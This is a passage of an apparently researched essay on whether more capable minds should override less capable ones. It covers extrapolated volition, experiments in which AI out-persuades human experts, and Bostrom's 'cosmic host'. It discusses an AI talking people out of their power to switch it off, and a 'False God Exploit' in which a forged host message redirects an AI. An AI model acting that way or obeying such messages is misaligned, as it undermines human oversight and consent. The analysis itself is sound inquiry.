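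The volition is "coherent" where people's extrapolated wishes agree. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%, so this is not a simple majority vote. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account, gives an example in which nearly everyone might agree that they don't want to be turned into paperclips but disagree about the best pizza topping. The machine should then prevent people from being turned into paperclips and let them choose their own toppings. If people's wishes proved too unpredictable, Yudkowsky would have the machine ask its programmers or shut down rather than guess.

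He does not offer this as a method anyone could use soon. According to Arbital, it is far too difficult for a first attempt at advanced AI, partly because even "know more" is hard to define.

Someone also has to decide whose wishes to include. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, objects that animals' interests would count only as far as humans cared about them. He compares extrapolating only human wishes to extrapolating only those of men, or of one AI company's chief executive. Arbital answers that a small group strongly opposed to hurting animals could prevail, because few people would gain much from hurting them. That might protect animals, but their lives would still be judged by human standards. Including ants' own extrapolated wishes would bring back the council's problem.

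### An ant that understood would not be an ant

Conitzer doubts that it makes sense to ask what ants would want to do about relativity, because to understand it, "the ants would have to be different from what they are". Many different creatures could count as an ant with a much better mind. Some might love space travel and others might hate it, and nothing about the ant as it is now determines whose preferences should count as the ant's own. If the council gave up on that question and maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be acting on its own view of what is good for ants.

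Yudkowsky found a similar difficulty with human babies. A six-month-old has no goal of becoming an adult, so a machine that extrapolated only from the baby's present mind might turn it into something its parents would find horrifying. He would therefore also count other people's wishes about babies. This wouldn't work for ants, because no ant understands what ants could become.

Learning alone can change what someone wants. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to be chief with an equally intelligent computer scientist who wants to know how a mathematical pattern will turn out. They differ only in what they have learned. Predicting someone's wishes should be even harder if the way their mind works has to change as well.

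The best reply is in Yudkowsky's essay, where he measures the "distance" of an extrapolated wish by how hard it would be to explain to the person now. Fred would agree about box B as soon as he heard where the diamond was. Other wishes would make sense to him only after years of education, and some never would. A more distant wish should count less as a reason to do something for him, but it can still be a strong reason to stop something. The machine should "listen carefully for 'no'". For example, if our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake very highly, for reasons we can't understand, the machine should not make us fill our lives with cheesecake, but perhaps it should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

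On this view, humans could cure ants of the fungus, because the cure serves something ants already pursue. But humans should not put ants on spaceships, because nothing ants do now suggests that they want to travel at close to the speed of light. A party's wishes can also apply to things it does not understand. Fred may never have heard of AI or paperclips, but he still would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips.

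This greatly reduces the guessing but doesn't eliminate it. To veto something on behalf of a distant future self, the machine has to guess what that self would say, and a wrong veto could do as much harm as a wrong action. If the council decided that wiser ants would object to antifungals, for example, colonies would die. Yudkowsky had second thoughts in the same essay about building these rules in from the start, because they might make it too hard to correct the designers' mistakes.

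People, presumably unlike ants, also have opinions about how they would like to change, such as wanting to be less angry or better informed. Yudkowsky's method relies on these opinions, so the comparison with ants may exaggerate how hard it would be to work out what people would want.

### Smaller gaps and moral facts

Conitzer suspects that many researchers who work on controlling AI have a much smaller gap in mind, where AI may surpass people in every subject, but only to a level a talented person could almost reach in one subject after a lifetime of study. People could then still contribute usefully to its decisions. This would be likely if Deutsch were right that people can understand anything explicable. Conitzer is not convinced, because humans appeared so recently that he finds it implausible that they are already close to the limit of intelligence. He also takes their difficulty in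 making sense of quantum physics as some evidence that their understanding has limits.

He thinks it more realistic that AI will far exceed people in only some respects, such as speed or engineering, which could still be enough to cause a catastrophe. An AI might also be far superior intellectually but have no experiences of its own, and so be unable to know what it is like to be human. People would then have information that it could not work out for itself, which would give it a reason to keep consulting them.

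Conitzer also argues that much depends on whether there are facts about right and wrong, as moral realism holds. If there are, a superintelligent AI would probably be better than people at discovering them, though its makers might still have to ensure that it acted on them. People might then feel more comfortable leaving decisions to it. If there are no such facts to guide the AI, mistakes in its instructions would be harder to avoid.

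However, moral realism would not help the AI act by people's own standards. Conitzer imagines an AI discovering that the right thing to do is to let humanity gradually go extinct and fill the universe with a society of lizards. People would have to accept this if they wanted the AI to do what was right, but not if they wanted it to respect their wishes. Yudkowsky thinks that if some moral argument would convince anyone who listened with an open mind, an AI that extrapolated people's wishes would find it anyway. But there could also be moral facts that no human argument would ever reach.

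### When agreement proves little

Unlike ants, people can talk to an AI, so it could ask them before it acted. But their agreement is good evidence for a proposal only if they would probably have rejected a bad one. Suppose half of all proposals are good, and people accept 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. A proposal they accept then has an 82% chance of being good. If a skilled persuader got them to accept 99% of the good ones and 95% of the bad ones, that chance would fall to 51%, barely above the 50% chance a proposal had before they were asked.

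*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive current AI is in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group talked to an AI about something unrelated to politics.

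The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world-championship debaters and professional fundraisers. They could prepare in advance, and some competed for prizes of £1,000. The AI models shifted opinions by about 14 points more than the control conversation. They beat the debaters by 6.0 points and the fundraisers by 5.9. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the kind of persuader.

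The researchers then coached some of the debaters, who could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at key moments. They also tested AI models that had to write short messages and wait before replying, as the debaters did.

| Persuader | Average words per message | Average delay before replying | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | – |
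| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 points lower |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 points lower |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 points lower |

Once restricted, the AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. It also made fewer checkable factual claims, down from about 37 per conversation to 12. Among all the human and AI persuaders, those who made more claims changed opinions more, whether or not the claims were accurate. People mostly could not tell when a persuader was making false claims.

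In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, fundraisers from a company that had worked for the charity for seven years raised about 7 pence more per person, and an AI raised about 21 pence more.

These results show that AI doesn't need to be far more intelligent than people to out-persuade experts. Most of its advantage seems to come from writing much more in the same time. The experiments don't show that AI can persuade people of almost anything. About half of those who began as opponents had not become supporters by the end, and the participants were paid volunteers with little at stake. The fundraisers and debaters were strangers to them, and a trusted friend or doctor might be more persuasive.

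It is unclear how persuasive a much more capable mind would be. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which using more facts did more to persuade people than using a larger model or tailoring messages to the listener. A persuader that relied on supplying more facts would eventually be limited by how fast people can read. But the models in those experiments probably understood their listeners no better than a perceptive person would. A mind that could predict which argument would work on someone might not need many facts.

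### Advocates, delay and refusal

People could limit how much an AI may write and how quickly it may reply. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, such limits removed the AI's advantage over coached debaters. But the AI would still be as persuasive as those debaters, and people would get less useful information from it. Limiting its speed also wouldn't stop it from making better arguments.

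Another safeguard is to give the less capable party an advocate who argues against the proposal. There is some evidence that AI has less of an advantage when an audience hears both sides. *This House Debates AI* (2026) reports that when independent raters judged formal debates between a language model and human experts, the model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth out of 21 debaters. This evidence is indirect because the raters were judging the quality of a debate, not deciding what to do with their own money or lives.

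A human advocate would probably struggle against a much more capable AI. An AI advocate might keep up, but people would have to trust it, and both AIs might come from the same company. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that when both sides use AI, the companies that build it could bias the result by deciding which positions their models will argue for. People might also have to choose between two AIs whose arguments they couldn't follow.

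Delay seems more promising. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so most of it would have worn off before a vote held ten months later. But the AI would have to stay silent in the meantime, because nobody has tested whether repeated conversations sustain the effect. *Artificial Influence* (2023) notes that AI never tires of talking. Waiting may also weaken the effect of a good argument as much as a bad one, and people can't wait ten months to decide about an epidemic.

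Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at what the AI intended to bring about and answer only yes or no. He worries that such a judge might reject moral progress. An American from 1800 who saw the America of 2000 might have been horrified by marriages between black and white people. The judge would also have to learn about the plan, and an AI that could describe it to the judge could also persuade the judge.

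The less capable party can also have a right to refuse help without giving reasons or winning the argument. Yudkowsky thinks that between people, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He writes in *What I Think, If Not Why* that his most painful memories are of people who acted on his behalf because they thought they knew better. But he does not extend the rule to very powerful machines. If Fred told a genie to stop arguing and grant a wish that would kill him, Yudkowsky would not call granting it help. A right to refuse help is easier to defend than a right to demand whatever one likes, but refusing can still be harmful, since ants that refused the antifungal would die of the fungus.

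A right to refuse is also of little use to people if the AI can talk them out of using it. They could list in advance the things they will not agree to in a conversation with it, such as giving up the power to switch it off. Like the ants' list of sacred things, this list would sometimes stop them from making a change that was good for them. They could reduce this problem by allowing changes to the list, but only if they still wanted them after a long period without contact with the AI.

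## Does greater capability give a party greater moral claims?

The less capable party can have a right to refuse help only if its wishes still count against those of the more capable party. Someone might doubt that they count because they think a more capable being matters more, is a better judge of what is right, or is dangerous to ignore. Each of these claims can be true without the others. For example, a patient can take a surgeon's advice without thinking that the surgeon's life is worth more, and a cashier can hand money to an armed robber without thinking that the robber matters more or knows better.

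### Could anyone matter more than a person?

Most people think a person has a higher moral status than a dog. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, quoted in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, says that raising a being's moral status means entitling it to more of some benefits and making it less eligible for some harms. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) gives the example of a house fire, where people would save a baby before a dog, and asks whether by the same reasoning they should save a superhuman AI before a human.

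Philosophers first debated this question in connection with drugs or genetic changes that might greatly improve human minds. Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, describes the worry that enhanced humans would have a higher moral status than persons, and that ordinary humans would then lose some of their "immunity to permissible harm". Scientists kill mice to test medicines for people. If the gap in moral status between enhanced humans and ordinary people were as large as the gap between people and mice, it might be permissible for enhanced humans to test their medicines on ordinary people.

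Allen Buchanan, a philosopher who works on enhancement, doubts that any moral status is higher than a person's. He treats personhood as a threshold, and all who cross it have equal status. To cross it, a being must be able to answer for its conduct by giving and responding to reasons. A far wiser and kinder being might deserve more admiration than we do, but it would not have a higher status. John Rawls compared equality of this kind to points inside a circle, all equally inside it even though some are nearer the centre.

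*Artificial Persons* (2026) takes a similar view, arguing that the ability to feel entitles a being to consideration, whereas personhood entitles it to respect as an equal. It notes that the reason chimpanzees can't vote is not that they feel less than humans do.

The threshold explains why a slow learner and a Nobel laureate have the same rights, but the philosopher Jeff McMahan has pointed out that it is hard to justify. If the ability to reason raises people above animals, defenders of the threshold have to explain why having more of it makes no difference among people. It is also suspicious that humans have put the last boundary just below themselves. Defenders have to explain why there couldn't be a smaller circle inside Rawls's circle that only much better minds could enter.

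Babies and some people with severe cognitive disabilities can't be held responsible for their actions, yet most people give them full moral status. If full status doesn't require the capacity for responsibility, people can't rank animals lower simply because animals lack it. A superintelligent AI would then also have a weaker case for claiming that its better reasoning gives it a higher moral status than people.

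Agar argues in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* that there are moral statuses above personhood, though no human could adequately describe what they require, because a being below a given status can't describe its criteria, much as a mouse can't describe what makes someone a person. He infers these higher statuses by induction from the ones we know about. But we know of very few, and the people who ranked them put themselves at the top. If people can't describe the criteria for a higher status, they also can't tell a being that meets them from one that only says it does.

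Douglas thinks Buchanan's response to the worry fails, but offers another. The threshold seems to merit more confidence than Agar's unknown criteria, since people can at least say what it requires. It doesn't remove every danger to humans, because a being can have a strong claim to something without having a higher status. Suppose there is enough electricity to keep 1,000 people alive or to run one machine that enjoys its existence a million times as much as a person does. Anyone who simply adds up happiness, like some of the universalist societies that Baum and colleagues describe, has to choose the machine.

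*Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) warns that beings with superhuman needs or status might gain a legitimate claim to scarce resources at humanity's expense. Whether they would depends on how they exceed us. Knowledge and power don't seem to raise anyone's claims, since a general doesn't matter more than a private. Speed might matter if the mind can feel, because an hour of pain would feel like about fourteen months to a mind that experienced everything 10,000 times faster than a person. *The Full Rights Dilemma* describes a hypothetical being that reasons brilliantly but feels nothing, and another that feels immense pleasure but can't think. Moral theories differ on whether either would be our superior, our equal or not a person at all.

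Agar concludes that people should not risk creating beings of higher status. He thinks that such beings would have especially great moral needs and that nobody has a duty to create those needs. This advice is sensible while people still have the choice, but it doesn't help if more capable beings already exist.

### The cosmic host

The draft *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) argues that more capable parties probably do have greater moral claims. It calls the being or beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale, including any universes beyond our own, the "cosmic host". Such a host might exist in several ways.

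| Possible member of the host | Why Bostrom takes it seriously | How it might affect people |
|---|---|---|
| Simulators | An advanced society could run many simulations of histories like ours, and we may be in one | It could change our world or end it, but might have reasons not to |
| Distant civilisations | The universe may be infinite, or large enough to contain many | It might meet us later, or act on what it expects us to do |
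| Civilisations in other universes | Some physical theories imply a multiverse | It could act only on what it expects us to do |
| Gods | Some religions teach that they exist | They could intervene now or after death |
| Future superintelligent AI | People may build it | It could affect people directly once it existed |

Having several possibilities makes it likelier that at least one is real. If each of the five had an independent 20% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 67%. But each would still have only a 20% chance, and a god might want something very different from a simulator. Many civilisations also wouldn't necessarily amount to a host, since each might control only a few galaxies.

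Bostrom argues that the host might care about places it doesn't control. He compares the host to parents who hope their child will take over the family farm but refuse to use a serum that would guarantee it, out of respect for the child's autonomy. The keepers in the zoo hypothesis might hold back for a similar reason. The host could still influence people indirectly, by making its treatment of things they care about elsewhere depend on how it expects them to behave.

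### Would its members agree on any norms?

Bostrom suggests that advanced civilisations might come to want similar things because similar pressures shaped them, or because they all took advice from superintelligent AI. Civilisations that met could develop norms, as human societies do. Others might coordinate without contact, by predicting one another's choices.

An invented example shows how that could work. Two civilisations will never communicate, but each can spend 1 unit to protect something the other values at 3 units. Suppose each believes there is a probability p that the other will make the same choice it does. A civilisation that helps expects a net gain of 3p − 1 units, and one that doesn't expects 3(1 − p), so helping looks better if p is above two-thirds. The probability might be that high for two civilisations that reason in very similar ways. If they are so different that p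 is one half, neither has a reason to help.

Some decision theorists reject the calculation even when p is high. One civilisation's choice has no effect on the other's, so each would be 1 unit better off by not helping, whatever the other did.

A difference in power makes cooperation less likely. A commenter on *Acausal normalcy*, a forum post about such cooperation, argues that a powerless being will gladly cooperate to avoid being crushed, while one that knows it is the most powerful probably has no interest in cooperating. The commenter adds that even very powerful beings may be unsure of their rank, which gives them some reason for caution. But a rule that holds only because a stronger party can impose it is closer to a command than a shared norm. People might be wise to obey it without having any moral reason to.

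Long communication delays between stars also make norms hard to negotiate or enforce, and a civilisation's wishes might change before it received a reply. Bostrom accepts that the host's members might be in conflict or have unrelated aims, though he thinks even enemies may want the same rules to end their fighting.

People can easily mistake their own culture's values for universal ones. One commenter on *Schelling goodness and shared morality as a goal* first argues that any civilisation would say it is good to stay open to new information, because a closed one adapts less well. The commenter then notes that openness appears as a consistent personality trait only in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. The example illustrates the risk, though personality research can't show what distant civilisations value.

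Today's AI models also differ about the host. *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, reports tests with 30 imaginary dilemmas in which a model could favour human welfare, less suffering or the host's wishes. ECL stands for evidential cooperation in large worlds, the kind of reasoning in the example of the two civilisations. According to the project's page, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, six simulated delegates with different moral outlooks, including one representing the host, drafted the principles given to the models.

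Without these principles, Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the host's wishes in 18% of cases. Given a version of them that treated the host as 90% likely to exist, it did so in 35%. The same version moved Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by only 3 percentage points and made OpenAI's GPT-5.1 less likely to favour the host. A version that left out aliens and simulations and kept mainly the reasoning about cooperation increased Gemini's shift to 25 points.

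Most of the tests used only three runs, and language models wrote the dilemmas, drawing on science fiction, fantasy and myth. The results are poor evidence of what a superintelligence would conclude. But the tested models learned from much of the same human writing and still disagreed, which is a reason not to assume that minds from different planets would agree.

### Why defer to it?

In *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, Bostrom (2022) thinks people could have both prudential and moral reasons to respect cosmic norms, if such norms exist. The prudential reason is that the host may be able to help or harm people. He compares their position to that of a worker who deals only with a junior manager but still pays attention to the senior manager, whose wishes affect what the junior manager does.

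Some of the moral reasons for deferring to the host don't require it to be wiser than people. A traveller sharing a sleeping compartment may have reason to leave the window open if everyone else wants it open, even if he is strong enough to shut it. A guest may have reason to follow the rules of the house. These comparisons support ordinary consideration for others better than they support deference, because nobody has shown that the universe belongs to the host, and the host, unlike the other travellers, has not told us what it wants.

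Morality might also partly consist of the host's norms. In *Base Camp*, Bostrom describes moral norms as slightly idealised versions of what a community praises and blames, with the powerful having more say in how those norms develop. He asks whether this leaves the weak at the mercy of the strong. He answers that norms protecting the weak may have arisen anyway, and that powerful beings who care about the weak could support such norms, but neither is guaranteed.

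Finally, the host might know better what is right. Bostrom asks why humans, with their peculiar evolution and troubled history, should be more reliable about morality than beings who surpass them in almost every other subject. Like Conitzer's point about moral realism, this argument assumes that there are moral facts to know.

There is some reason to defer to a more capable party's moral judgment. Suppose a person answers yes-or-no moral questions correctly 70% of the time, a more capable judge does so 95% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the judge is right about 89% of the time. But nobody can establish the 95% figure without already knowing the right answers. A judge that would benefit from a particular answer might also give that answer regardless of the truth, and then the person would learn nothing from it. The cosmic host that Bostrom hypothesizes,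 if it exists, hasn't told anyone its opinion. He suggests imagining how things look to an outsider, and keeping options open until people can hear from the host or come closer to its level of understanding.

### What the norms might ask of people

In *Base Camp*, Bostrom guesses that following cosmic norms would mean not harming things the host is likely to care about, cooperating where everyone can gain, contributing resources that cosmic norms would later govern, and being modest and willing to learn. He summarizes this as "Gentle nurturing benevolence for Earthly things, and humility before the Higher things". A small application is rescuing a bumblebee that strays into the house.

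In the 2024 draft, he applies the same idea to AI and says people should try to build a superintelligence that is a "good cosmic citizen", which respects the host's norms and doesn't insist on its own way. Such a superintelligence would be better than people at working out the norms and more able to act on them, so the host may want people to build it. If it concluded that the host would prefer it not to exist, it could shut itself down.

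That would limit the risk to the host, but not to humanity. An AI that served the host faithfully might sacrifice people if the host wanted it to. Bostrom says people may also want the AI to look after them, and thinks a little concern might help them a lot.

He then considers when the host would want superintelligence to be built. A delay of a century hardly matters on an astronomical timescale, though it could matter to a host that cares about people alive now. He worries more that a delay could prevent superintelligence from ever being built, because humanity might first die out or stagnate permanently. He therefore thinks the host would object less to a leading developer pausing for six months to check its safety measures than to governments imposing a six-month global moratorium. Competitors would eventually catch up with the developer, while support for a moratorium might harden and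 make it permanent.

Haste could also affect what kind of AI people build. Suppose hurrying raised the chance of ever building superintelligence from 80% to 95% but lowered the chance that it would be cooperative from 90% to 60%. The chance of a cooperative superintelligence would then fall from 72% to 57%. Bostrom calls the effect of timing on an AI's character very unclear, and he doesn't claim to have weighed every consideration. His argument therefore gives little support for hurrying, even if the host exists and wants company.

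He suggests that the host might prefer an AI whose goals are easy to satisfy. Most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. An AI with similar preferences would have less reason to fight its neighbours, and it might be easier to build than one that fully shared human values.

### Could deference justify anything?

People who know nothing about a powerful being's wishes can attribute almost any wish to it. *God the Cosmic Host and AI Creation* (2024) takes Bostrom's draft as support for religious belief, arguing that it is incoherent to trust in a superhuman future for humanity while doubting that superhuman intelligence already exists. Even if that were right, the argument wouldn't show what such an intelligence wants. Believers could take the answer from their scriptures, and a technology company could decide that the intelligence wants the company's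 products.

The LessWrong post reports two related objections that language models produced when discussing Bostrom's draft. Claude Opus 4.1 called the cosmic host a flight from politics, meaning that it could distract people from deciding for themselves what they want from AI. Gemini described a "False God Exploit", in which someone takes advantage of an AI's willingness to defer to the host. An attacker might, for example, send the AI a fake message from the host. The AI would need a way to check whether the message was genuine, and nobody knows what a genuine one would look like.

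Very large stakes make the problem worse. In the thought experiment Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward. If you think there is a one in a billion chance that he will deliver something worth 10<sup>15</sup> times as much as the wallet, the expected gain is a million wallets. By the same reasoning, people could justify any sacrifice to a sufficiently powerful host. Bostrom lists Pascal's mugging in *Base Camp* as a question for future research. He also says that a person who saves a bumblebee needn't calculate how many bees they could save and devote their life to saving them.

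One answer is that for every host that might reward a sacrifice, another might punish it. If people have no evidence about which is more likely, the two possibilities cancel out, leaving people with only their ordinary reasons for acting. Bostrom could reply that people aren't completely ignorant, because many kinds of host would probably prefer cooperative and modest neighbours. That seems plausible, but people already have good reasons to be cooperative and modest, and acting on them usually requires little sacrifice. Only much better evidence of what the host wants would justify a demand to hurry the development of superintelligence or hand over a planet.
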